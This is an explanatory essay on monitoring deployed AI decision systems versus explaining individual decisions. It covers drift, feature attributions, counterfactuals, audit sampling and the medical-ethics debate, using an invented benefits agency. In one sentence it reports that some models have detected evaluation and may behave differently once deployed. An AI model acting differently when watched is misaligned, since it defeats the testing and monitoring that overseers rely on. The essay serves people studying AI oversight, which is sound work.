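# Monitoring the Performance of Deployed AI Systems Instead of Explaining Each Decision

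## Monitoring a deployed system and explaining one of its decisions

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to decide, or help staff decide, who gets a loan, which scan needs a second look, and who qualifies for a benefit. Many of these systems are black boxes. *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for a system whose path from input to output nobody can follow at an ordinary human level, because it has too many parameters or combines them in too complicated a way. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also includes systems that a company keeps secret, even if the formula is simple.

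People can oversee a deployed AI system by monitoring it or by seeking explanations of its individual decisions. Monitoring means repeatedly measuring the system's inputs, outputs and errors while it is in real use. An individual explanation is an account of why the system gave a particular output for a particular case. Much of the dispute over whether good measurements can replace explanations arises because monitoring describes a population of decisions rather than a single one.

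### An invented benefits agency

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 applications for a state benefit every month and gets 5% of them wrong. Nobody at the agency knows which 500 decisions are wrong. To estimate the number of errors, experts draw an audit sample of 400 applications at random each month and decide them again. On average, they will find 20 errors. Speakers of a minority language make up 2% of applicants, or 200 people a month, and about eight of them will be in the sample.

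The experts' answer serves as the label, meaning the correct answer against which the agency checks the system's output. Errors can go either way. If "positive" means "entitled to the benefit", a false positive is an approval for someone who is not entitled, and a false negative is a refusal for someone who is. The 500 errors might divide like this:

| | Entitled | Not entitled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
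| System approves | 7,700 | 200 (false positives) | 7,900 |
| System refuses | 300 (false negatives) | 1,800 | 2,100 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The false negative rate, the share of entitled people whom the system refuses, is 3.75% (300 out of 8,000). The false positive rate, the share of people without entitlement whom it approves, is 10% (200 out of 2,000). The overall error rate is 5%. Someone who has been refused will care about the share of refusals that are wrong, which is one in seven (300 out of 2,100). The agency's files contain only the numbers of approvals and refusals. The other figures in the table require labels, which the agency has for 400 cases.

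### What monitoring records

Rao, Keller and colleagues count any type of measurement as monitoring if it happens after the system is at least partly in operation (*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026). The definition in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) also requires someone to interpret the measurements to detect failures, diagnose them and prescribe a correction.

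Both definitions distinguish monitoring from testing, which happens at fixed points before release and under controlled conditions. Rao and colleagues argue that testing is not enough because a laboratory cannot reproduce the variety of real use and many AI systems give different outputs for the same input. They add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently once deployed.

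*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor as capturing inputs and predictions and calculating figures that would reveal a departure from expected behaviour. For each application, the benefits agency would store the inputs (declared income, savings, household size) and the output, ideally with the score behind it. It would later add the outcome, either the experts' answer or the ruling on an appeal. The agency would also need to record the applicant's group, so that it could calculate an error rate for the 200 minority-language speakers, and the version of the system that made the decision. If errors jumped in June and the log showed that the supplier had installed an update on the last day of May, an investigation would start with that update.

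Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, which they drew from three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The examples on the right apply the categories to the invented agency.

| Category | Question | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of audited decisions that are wrong |
| Operational | Does it keep up a consistent service? | Hours offline, waiting time per application |
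| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output of high quality? | Whether caseworkers understand the output |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Forged entries that exploit a weakness in the system |
| Compliance | Does it meet laws and directives? | Whether refusal letters contain what the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether entitled families stop applying |

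Error rates fall under functionality monitoring. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners in this area worry less about what to measure than about how to measure it, citing obstacles such as missing labels and drift. Differences between groups have no category of their own, though workshop participants raised them under large-scale impacts. The report is mainly about generative AI, but Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

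Monitoring in practice is less balanced than the table. In the 136 studies that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, drift and predictive performance get far more attention, and have more mature tools, than responsible use does. Only one study monitored whether the system was valuable to the organisation running it.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. To notice a change, the agency needs to compare the present with a reference period, usually the months around launch.

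Write X for the input and Y for the correct answer. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and there are two ways to factor it:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(Y | X) is the probability of an answer given the input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) distinguishes the kinds of drift by which factor changes.

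In **covariate shift**, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same, so the mix of inputs is new but any given input still has the same correct answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian in the dark, but the model was trained on few dark images. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a costly case in which a start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used university students as healthy controls. The two sets of samples were easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormone levels and diet, but real patients would not differ from healthy men of their own age in that way.

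In **label shift**, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. The correct answers occur with different frequencies, but the inputs that go with each answer look as they did before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia predictor trained on data from August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and then used during an outbreak. An outbreak doesn't change the symptoms a disease produces, as *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) stresses, but it makes a coughing patient more likely to have pneumonia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 5% of everyone else does. The share of coughing patients who have pneumonia then rises from under 2% when the disease affects 0.1% of patients to 46% when it affects 5%. So P(Y | X) changes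 here too, but only because P(Y) did, and an analyst who knows the new frequency of pneumonia can recompute it.

In **concept drift**, the relation between the input and the correct answer changes. *Machine Learning Q and AI* (Raschka, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter, where messages may keep the same features while a new spamming strategy changes which of those features indicate spam. Concept drift can also occur at the benefits agency if a legislature raises the income ceiling. The agency should then approve an application in April that it should have refused in March, even though every field on the form is the same. Since neither the applications nor the system's answers need to change, statistics on inputs and outputs can stay steady while the error rate rises.

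A real change often combines these types. For example, a recession brings the agency more applications from people who have just lost a job and also raises the share of applicants who are entitled.

### Explaining one refusal

One of the 2,100 refusals went to an applicant with a monthly income of £1,450 and savings of £6,000, who wants to know the reason. In India, the Reserve Bank of India requires lenders to state in writing the main reasons for rejecting a loan application. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a bank whose credit model combines several hundred decision trees. Unlike a simpler model, it has no coefficient, or fixed weight, for income that the bank could quote. The bank could name the feature that mattered most for cases like this one, or the change that would have reversed the decision. A loan officer could also write a sentence afterwards,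 but it may have little to do with what the model computed.

A *feature attribution* names the features that mattered and puts a number on each. In the account that Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give, it divides the credit or blame for one prediction among the inputs, always in comparison with some reference point. Suppose the benefits system approves at a score of 0.50, gives this applicant 0.35 and gives applicants on average 0.80. The attribution then has to divide a difference of −0.45 between income and savings. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, does it by filling in the applicant's details one at a time and letting other applicants supply the rest:

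- With only the income filled in, the average score falls from 0.80 to 0.50.
- With only the savings filled in, it falls from 0.80 to 0.75.
- With both filled in, it is 0.35.

Income therefore lowers the score by 0.30 if it comes first and by 0.40 if it comes after savings. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives −0.35 for income and −0.10 for savings. These contributions depend on the reference. If the reference were the average refused applicant, whose score might be 0.20, this applicant's score would be 0.15 higher, and the contributions of the same two inputs would have to add up to 0.15. The applicant also cannot work out from −0.35 what income would have changed the decision.

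A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, the system would have approved the application if the income had been £1,300 and everything else the same. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example is a loan refused at an income of £30,000 that the bank would have granted at £45,000. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but there are usually several candidates, and a change the person can make may be more helpful than the smallest one. The agency can find such a change by running altered copies of the application through the system until the outcome is different, so nobody has to disclose the system's inner workings.

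Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. For a benefit, contesting is probably the main use, since few people would cut their income to qualify. If the applicant earns £1,250 but a clerk typed £1,450, the counterfactual shows that the typing error decided the case.

A counterfactual explanation guarantees only that the specific change it describes would have altered the decision. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a 32-year-old loan applicant who learns that a balance of $14,000 instead of $4,000 would have brought approval. The applicant will naturally assume that $15,000 would also have been enough, and that the answer will still hold at age 34, when the money has been saved. With a complicated model, both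 assumptions may be false.

An *interpretable model* is simple enough for people to read its actual rule. The benefits agency's rule might be to refuse anyone whose monthly income is above £1,300 or whose savings are above £10,000, and to approve everyone else. The applicant can then see that income alone caused the refusal and that the £6,000 did not affect it. Rules this short are sometimes accurate enough for serious work. Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system in US courts that requires more than 130 factors.

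Attributions and counterfactuals for a black box are post hoc explanations, which means a separate method produces them after the fact while the black box still makes the decisions. Typically, as Babic and colleagues explain, a second algorithm fits a simple function to the black box's outputs, not to the original data. The fit cannot be perfect, because a perfect copy could replace the original. A counterfactual need not involve such a copy, but it describes the model's behaviour at only two points, the real application and the altered one. An interpretable model avoids this kind of gap because the explanation and the decision come from the same function.

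The traditional objection to always using an interpretable model is that it reduces accuracy, a trade-off that *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes as contentious. Rudin calls it a myth for structured data with meaningful features, such as the fields of a form. Recent results favor this view but don't quite settle the question. The compact model in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) closes much, but not all, of the accuracy gap with 14 to 28 times fewer fitted components than three larger competitors. Babic and colleagues expect a real loss of accuracy for images and genetic sequences. Readability is also limited, because rule lists and decision trees become harder to follow as they grow, as *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out, and a list of 400 rules is transparent only in principle.

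### A population and a case

The one-in-seven error rate covers a month of refusals. It gives the applicant with £1,450 some reason to appeal, but it does not show whether this refusal is one of the 300 wrong ones or the 1,800 right ones. The counterfactual shows where the line between approval and refusal falls for this applicant, but it gives no information about the other 2,099 refusals. It also does not show whether this refusal was a mistake, which somebody has to check against the law or a payslip.

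Averages can also hide failures that affect a small group. If the error rate for minority-language speakers doubled to 10%, the agency would make ten more mistakes a month, but its overall error rate would rise only from 5.0% to 5.1%. Leest and colleagues warn that such failures stay invisible unless somebody breaks the overall figures down by subgroup. A caseworker reading explanations one by one might well miss the problem too, if each explanation looked reasonable by itself.

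Monitoring and explanation overlap somewhat. Leest and colleagues count detecting out-of-distribution inputs as a monitoring method, although it flags single cases that lie far from anything in the training data. And an interpretable model's rule covers every application, including future ones. But no one can work out the error rate from the rule alone, because that rate depends on who applies and on what the right answers turn out to be.

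## The argument that measured reliability can replace explanation

Most of the people who argue that good measurements can replace explanations write about medicine. The philosopher Alex John London set out the case in 2019, and later authors either build on it or answer it. Put together from several of them, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Doctors already use treatments that nobody can explain, because tests have shown that they work.
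2. Where people understand the causes poorly, a careful test is a better guide than a theory.
3. Post hoc explanations do not give real understanding of a black box.
4. A simpler system that people can follow is less accurate, and lost accuracy harms patients.
5. All that matters about a decision is whether it is correct.

Doctors may therefore use a black box for a task if tests show that it does the task better than the alternatives.

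Nobody states the claim about correctness this bluntly, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The conclusion also covers only tests before launch, so an agency that wants to defend an opaque system by citing its current error rate needs another premise about what happens after launch.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes London on both drugs. It also cites the cardiologist Eric Topol, who says that electroconvulsive therapy is highly effective against severe depression, though nobody knows why.

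Clinical judgement can be just as opaque. A doctor who gives an 80-year-old with kidney disease a lower dose than trial patients received is going beyond the published evidence, and may be unable to say what the decision is based on. London compares such judgement to a model of associations in the doctor's head that other people cannot inspect.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard consider this a powerful objection to banning opaque systems altogether, but point out that it doesn't settle whether we should prefer an interpretable system when we can get one. A patient may take lithium because no better-understood drug works as well, but would presumably choose a better-understood drug that was equally effective.

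Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, doubt that current practice is a good standard. They argue that although doctors may accept unexplained treatments, medicine should still try to find out why those treatments work. They also argue that medicine does demand some knowledge of how complex equipment works. For example, only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because it can fail in ways that the operator has to control.

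That is a fair point, but it probably justifies asking for less than an explanation of every output. A radiographer has to know what spoils an image and how much radiation is too much, but gets no explanation of why each image came out as it did. Similarly, the user of an AI system would need to know when it is likely to be wrong. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi asked for this kind of transparency in a 2020 talk, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. For instance, doctors should know if the developers trained a model on a population unlike their own patients.

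### When a test is a better guide than a theory

London uses two medical cases to show that trusting a plausible explanation more than a test can harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that this was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. In one large trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed the disease and died more often than the control group, and the organisers stopped the trial early.

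This premise applies only in fields where people know some of the causes but not all. A structural engineer's explanation of why a bridge will carry a given load is a good reason to trust the bridge, because engineers know most of what matters.

This limitation matters outside medicine. At the invented benefits agency, the correct answer to an application depends on an income ceiling that the legislature wrote into the law, not on a fact of nature that a theory might get wrong. If the system refused people because of their postcode, the agency would know without a trial that this was a bad reason. Babic and colleagues direct their argument mainly at health care, partly because medicine has established ways of showing that a product works when nobody can explain it. They think the argument may extend to other fields with similar features.

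Cinà and colleagues question whether clinical trials are as dependable as the argument requires. Trials are slow and expensive, their results can soon be out of date, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary clinics. Because few drug trials succeed, Cinà and colleagues also suggest using explanations to discard implausible models before anyone pays for a trial.

London draws the opposite conclusion from the same record. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, even though developers usually have a theory of why each one should work. If plausible theories reliably predicted success, more of these drugs should succeed. London's argument seems stronger, although an odd explanation can still reveal a crude error with little effort.

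Cinà and colleagues raise another objection that is harder to answer. They call the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy, because a developer can test a system thoroughly and also make it explainable. They agree that the failures of medical theory show that explanations cannot replace tests. But to show that a hospital can do without explanations, one has to argue that they are useless or cost too much.

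### Whether an approximate explanation is any use

Babic and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations are close to useless for doctors. Such explanations only approximate the black box, so the reasons they give may not be the ones behind its prediction. They give doctors what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works. Changing a few pixels of a scan can also produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. After an accident, an investigator may have to piece together partial explanations of several black-box components.

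Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about explanations for individual patients. People hope that explanations will create trust and reduce bias, and Ghassemi and colleagues consider rigorous internal and external validation a more direct way to do both. Internal validation tests a model on held-back data from the same source as its training data. External validation uses data from elsewhere, such as another hospital.

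A later paper, *Justifiability and AI* by Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), adds a geometrical argument about LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple linear model around a single case. A straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. So if a bank used LIME to explain to an applicant, Steve, why it had refused him a loan, the weights in his explanation would differ from those in the explanation for another applicant, Stacey, even though both explanations describe the same model.

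Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but deny that this makes them worthless. Scientists learn a lot from idealised models that are literally false, and people rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgement. They argue that doctors need functional understanding, which includes being able to predict how the output would change if the input did. A doctor who learns that slightly lower blood pressure would have moved a patient into the high-risk group knows something useful about the system, even if the method did not recover its inner workings. The paper cites experiments in which explanations helped users in this way, though other experiments have found no benefit or even harm.

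Part of the disagreement is about the word "understanding". Babic and colleagues mean knowledge of what happens inside the model, which post hoc methods do not provide. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring mean a practical skill. The defence of explanations therefore also depends on tests, because to find out whether explanations give doctors that skill, someone has to compare doctors who receive them with doctors who don't.

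It still weakens the premise considerably. If the value of an explanation depends on the method and the task, there is no good reason to dismiss all explanations in advance. The premise also doesn't apply to interpretable models, which Babic and colleagues exempt from their criticism, so the case against requiring such models has to rest on accuracy.

### Accurate systems and healthier patients

A less accurate diagnostic test misses more cases of disease or sends more healthy people for treatment. For London, a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for these errors. Rudin replies that interpretable models often match the accuracy of black boxes on structured data, and where they do, choosing the simpler model does not reduce accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard endorse that reply in passing, but their main objection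 is that a more accurate system does not necessarily make patients healthier.

One reason is that doctors may not use it. People sometimes keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform well. This is called algorithm aversion, and it is most common among experts in the field, among people who have seen the system make a mistake, and when the system seems opaque. Because of it, a less accurate system could lead to more correct decisions. In an invented example, doctors working alone are right in 85% of cases. They can use a black box that is right in 95% of cases but that they follow only half the time, more or less at random, or an interpretable system that is right in 92% and that they follow nine times out of ten.

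| | Accuracy of the system | Share of cases in which doctors follow it | Accuracy of the final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 95% | 50% | 90.0% |
| Interpretable system | 92% | 90% | 91.3% |

The less accurate system gives better decisions here, but it would not with different numbers. Some evidence also supports London's view. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report that members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other settings.

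Doctors also want different things from different systems. In a study that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard describe, some pathologists wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible. Others wanted it only to point out suspicious regions of an image, which they would then judge themselves. They didn't need it to be very accurate for that, and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard suggest that knowing why the system picked out a region may matter more to these pathologists.

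Systems can also fail for more ordinary reasons. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs. Google trained it on well-lit, perfectly centred images, and it was about 90% accurate, roughly the same as humans. Real clinics produced many dark, blurred or off-centre images. The system was much worse at these and could not read some of them at all, so it became a burden on the nurses who had to use it.

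All this is a much weaker objection to London's proposal than to treating a laboratory accuracy score as sufficient, because the proposal includes trials that compare the system with current care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Babic and colleagues likewise want regulators to ask how a device performs when its intended users operate it. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) similarly treats opacity as a problem insofar as it may stop a model from working on new patients or stop doctors and machines from making good decisions together.

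The objection changes what people should monitor. If caseworkers at the benefits agency can overrule the system, the agency needs to know the error rate of the final decisions as well as the system's own error rate. It also needs to know how often caseworkers overrule the system and whether they are right to.

### Dialysis machines and donor organs

The claim that only correctness matters is plausible for a diagnosis. Babic and colleagues give the example of a neural network that recognises more than 15 types of irregular heartbeat from an electrocardiogram. They would use the network if it were more accurate than any model that people can follow.

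They would decide differently if a hospital had too few dialysis machines and used an AI system's predictions of kidney damage to determine who was eligible for one. They would then use an interpretable model from the start, with procedures and reasons fixed in advance, even if it was less accurate. They think procedural fairness justifies the lost accuracy.

This is a large exception, because public bodies ration many things besides dialysis, such as social housing and school places. It also shows a limit to what an error rate can measure. Even if a system predicted kidney damage perfectly, the hospital would still have to decide whether to put the sickest patients first, or the youngest, or those who had waited longest. Until somebody makes that choice, there is no correct ranking to compare with the system's.

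Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, two of whom also worked on the 2021 paper, return to the problem using the example of donor organs, and put less weight on being able to read the model. They imagine a simple, transparent rule that weighs all the accepted medical factors properly but cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Understanding this rule would make people trust it less. The three argue that patients need a justification, meaning good moral reasons for the decision, which can concern the procedure, the resulting distribution, or both.

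In another example from Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 100 patients are waiting for an organ. The first 50 places in the queue go to White patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 go to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. That order would be very hard to justify, and anyone can see the problem by looking at the queue, without examining how the model works. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if they cannot understand it.

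This supports monitoring only up to a point. An agency that records its outputs can examine how they are distributed. But Babic, Cohen and Savulescu also allow that a society may want to keep race or religion out of the calculation whatever the consequences. The agency cannot confirm this from outcome records, because groups can fare equally well under a model that uses race and unequally under one that does not. Somebody has to know what goes into the model and preferably how the model uses it. The earlier advice to choose an interpretable model therefore still seems right for rationing.

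### From a test before launch to monitoring

Most of these writers defend testing before launch. Ghassemi and colleagues ask for validation, and Babic and colleagues ask for well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. As of 2021, most AI-based medical devices in the United States had reached the market by showing substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A single good trial would therefore be a big improvement, but it would not show how well the device performs in its third year of use.

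London goes further, arguing that developers should name the tasks for which tests have shown a system to be accurate, much as regulators specify the conditions for which doctors can prescribe a drug, and should discourage other uses. On this view, predicting who will die under current care doesn't make a model fit to decide who needs more care. London applies this reasoning to a well-known pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. London also wants hospitals to plan for audits after launch and to reassess accuracy as clinical conditions change.

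The COVID-19 pandemic showed how fast conditions can change. In its early months, many hospitals adopted a tool from the software company Epic to predict which patients would soon deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think using it then was arguably no riskier than the alternatives, since doctors knew so little about the disease. Eight months later, the tool was still the same despite changes in the virus, the patients and the treatments. Theunissen and Browning argue that by then hospitals should no longer have relied on it without independent testing. They conclude that nobody can validate a system once and for all.

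The argument for continuous monitoring further assumes that a test result is a reason to rely on a system only while conditions resemble those of the test, and that repeated measurement will reveal a loss of reliability early enough for somebody to act. The pandemic supports the first assumption. The second is an empirical claim that the philosophical literature mostly takes for granted, and it could easily be false in a particular case. If an agency learns the correct answers two years late, it can calculate an error rate every month, but each rate will describe decisions made two years earlier.

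People who disagree about the value of explanations tend to agree that deployed systems should be monitored. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring defend post hoc explanations but also want detailed surveillance of medical AI after it reaches the market. Ghassemi doubts that explanations help doctors with individual patients, but would use them to audit and monitor systems, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. Cinà and colleagues add that a doctor who notices a strange explanation for one patient can report it, which may reveal a wider fault. Explanations can therefore be part of monitoring, and accepting the case for continuous measurement doesn't require giving them up.

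Theunissen and Browning also think an accuracy figure is of little use by itself. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Patients accept a consent form before an operation because they already trust medicine as an institution, with its long training, certification and peer supervision. Similarly, an accuracy score reassures doctors only if they have grounds to trust the people who produced it.

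Theunissen and Browning therefore ask for an *institutional explanation*, which describes the people and procedures behind a system. It covers what the designers wanted the system to do, how they involved doctors, which patients it is less reliable for, and when it will next be audited. They describe a cancer patient whose doctors urged another round of chemotherapy because a system predicted that it would make a recurrence less likely. The doctors could not say how the developers had trained the system, for which cancers it was most reliable, or when anyone had last evaluated it. Even if the system had an excellent record, neither the doctors nor the patient could make use of that record. The proposal mostly keeps the argument from reliability, but adds a way for people to question the error rate they are asked to trust.

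### The comparison with drugs

Many doctors could not describe the trials that persuaded the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, to approve a particular drug. Babic and colleagues argue that doctors can still prescribe it with good reason, because they know that the FDA approved it and that other experts scrutinise and use it. They think doctors could trust medical AI on the same basis. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu make the same point about paracetamol, which people trust although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. They add that this trust depends on institutions, since people would not trust an FDA-approved drug if they generally believed that the FDA had no interest in patient safety.

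The comparison with paracetamol shows that people can reasonably trust something they don't understand, but it is weaker over time. Paracetamol is the same molecule it was decades ago, so an old trial is still evidence about it. But an AI supplier can install a new version of its system, and the earlier test results then describe a model the hospital no longer uses.

The inputs can also change while the model stays the same, which is called covariate shift. Suppose an eye-scanning system misjudges 2% of sharp images and 20% of blurred ones. In a test where 95% of the images are sharp, its error rate is 2.9%. In a clinic where only 60% are sharp, it is 9.2%. Cinà and colleagues cite this sensitivity to inputs as one reason AI needs more oversight than other medical interventions. Another is that AI can spread quickly, potentially affecting a large part of the population.

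A hospital that accepts an update to its model has to test the system again, but if it keeps the model fixed, it risks ending up like the hospitals whose COVID tool stayed the same while the disease changed.

However, the effects of drugs are less constant than this contrast suggests. Penicillin is still the same molecule, but many bacteria have evolved resistance to it, so the same treatment for the same infection may now have a different result, which is similar to concept drift. People also keep looking for harm after a drug or vaccine is in use. The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccines proved very effective, but an increased incidence of blood clots became apparent as large numbers of people received them.

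Pulse oximeters illustrate the risk of relying on explanation instead of measured reliability. These devices shine light through a finger and estimate the oxygen in the blood from the light that comes out the other side. Engineers understand the principle well. But Theunissen and Browning report that a study published in late 2020 showed that pulse oximeters often overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin, so a patient in danger can appear safe. Developers had tested the technology in a predominantly white community. Understanding how the device worked did not prevent the error, and researchers found its extent by comparing the readings with blood samples.

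The comparison with drugs therefore supports monitoring more than a single approval before launch. But monitoring an AI system can be harder than monitoring a drug. Someone who gets a rash after taking a tablet can report it. A patient whose scan the system wrongly cleared may feel well for months, and an applicant the benefits agency wrongly refused may believe the refusal was correct.

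## Finding out which outputs were wrong

Developers test a system before launch on cases whose correct answers they already have, but somebody has to find the answers for the cases it handles after launch. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that in health care these answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive, and that clinicians tend to check deployed models manually and only occasionally.

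Labels come from four main sources:

| Source | Delay | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes, such as a loan default or a biopsy | Weeks to years | Low, if somebody already records them | Many cases have no outcome, and other events affect it |
| Experts who re-decide a random sample | Days to weeks | High per case | Experts make mistakes and disagree |
| User corrections: overrides, appeals, complaints | Minutes to months | Low | They cover only errors that somebody notices and reports |
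| A second AI model that judges the outputs | Seconds to hours | Low per case, plus expert labels to check the judge | The judge misses errors and flags correct outputs |

A lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. The outcome can also be a poor label for whether the decision was right, because a borrower who loses a job may default on a loan that was sensible when the lender granted it. The invented benefits agency has no such outcome to check, because nothing that happens to applicants later shows whether they were entitled to benefits in March.

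The agency therefore needs experts to decide the sampled applications again. If each one takes half an hour, a monthly audit sample of 400 takes 200 hours, which is more than one full-time job. The experts should reach their own decision before they see the system's, or they may defer to it.

Even careful experts misjudge some outputs. If they notice 90% of the system's errors but also mark 2% of its correct decisions as wrong, they will report an error rate of 6.4% when the true rate is 5%. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians independently judged the same 50 AI answers. One considered 52% of them appropriate and the other 70%. An agency can reduce reviewers' mistakes by having two people judge each case and a third settle their disagreements, but that at least doubles the cost.

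### Why complaints and overrides mislead

The agency wrongly refuses 300 people a month and wrongly approves 200. Suppose a fifth of the people it wrongly refused appeal and win. The agency then learns of 60 of its 500 errors. It learns of none of the wrong approvals, since people rarely complain about money they should not have received.

The number of successful appeals can also change even if the error rate stays the same. If a charity starts helping people appeal and successful appeals double to 120, the system will look twice as bad. If the agency moves the appeal instructions to the back of the refusal letter and fewer people appeal as a result, the system will seem to improve.

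Overrides have a similar weakness, because caseworkers overrule only the decisions they look at and doubt. A fall in overrides may mean the system has improved or caseworkers have stopped paying attention. Some overrides are also wrong. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) expect the same problem with reports of patient harm from medical devices, which they consider too rare to be a sufficient check.

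In a random sample, every decision has the same chance of being checked, whether or not anybody noticed a problem. Complaints don't give an error rate, but they are still worth reading because they can reveal a new kind of failure within days. The agency can then look for that failure in the sample.

### How precise an audit is

Experts who find 20 errors in 400 cases will estimate an error rate of 5%, but another random sample might have contained 15 errors or 26. The usual 95% margin for a share p in a sample of n cases is:

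margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.021

The estimate is therefore 5%, plus or minus about 2 points. If the agency drew many samples and calculated a range this way for each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. In a month with 10,000 applications, this range is equivalent to roughly 290 to 710 wrong decisions.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the agency needs about four times as many labels, or 1,600, to halve it. The total number of applications hardly affects the margin. A sample of 400 from a million decisions is almost as precise as a sample of 400 from 10,000.

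Estimates quickly become less precise when the agency looks at only some of the cases in the sample. The sample will contain about 84 refusals, of which 12 are wrong. This error rate of one in seven is the one that matters to a refused applicant, but its margin of error is 7.5 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 22%. The sample will include only about eight minority-language speakers, so an estimate for them is nearly useless.

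### Checking more cases where errors are likely

The agency can get more out of 400 labels if it has some idea where the errors are. Suppose 2,000 of the month's applications have scores close to the cut-off of 0.50, and that these contain 420 of the 500 errors. The agency could draw half its sample from this group and half from the other 8,000 applications:

| | Applications | Checked | Errors found | Applications per checked case | Estimated errors |
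|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score near the cut-off | 2,000 | 200 | 42 | 10 | 420 |
| All others | 8,000 | 200 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 44 | | 500 |

The raw error rate, 44 errors in 400 cases or 11%, is too high because the agency deliberately looked where errors were common. To correct for this, the agency weights each case by the number of applications it represents, which brings the estimate back to 5%. The margin of error shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.6. About 220 labels would be enough to match the old margin.

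This works only if the score helps to predict errors. If both groups had an error rate of 5%, the same split would widen the margin to about 2.5 points. The agency should also keep checking the confident decisions, even though experts find few errors there. If the income ceiling rose and the system kept refusing people who had become entitled, many of them would have scores far from the cut-off.

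### A second model as judge

Suppose the agency also runs a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions from applicants every month. The chatbot can word a good answer in many ways, so the agency cannot check its answers just by comparing them with a list. It could have a second language model, called a judge, check them. The judge receives the question, the answer, the relevant rules and a *rubric*, which is a written list of criteria. The criteria might be that the amounts match the law and that the answer mentions the deadline for an appeal.

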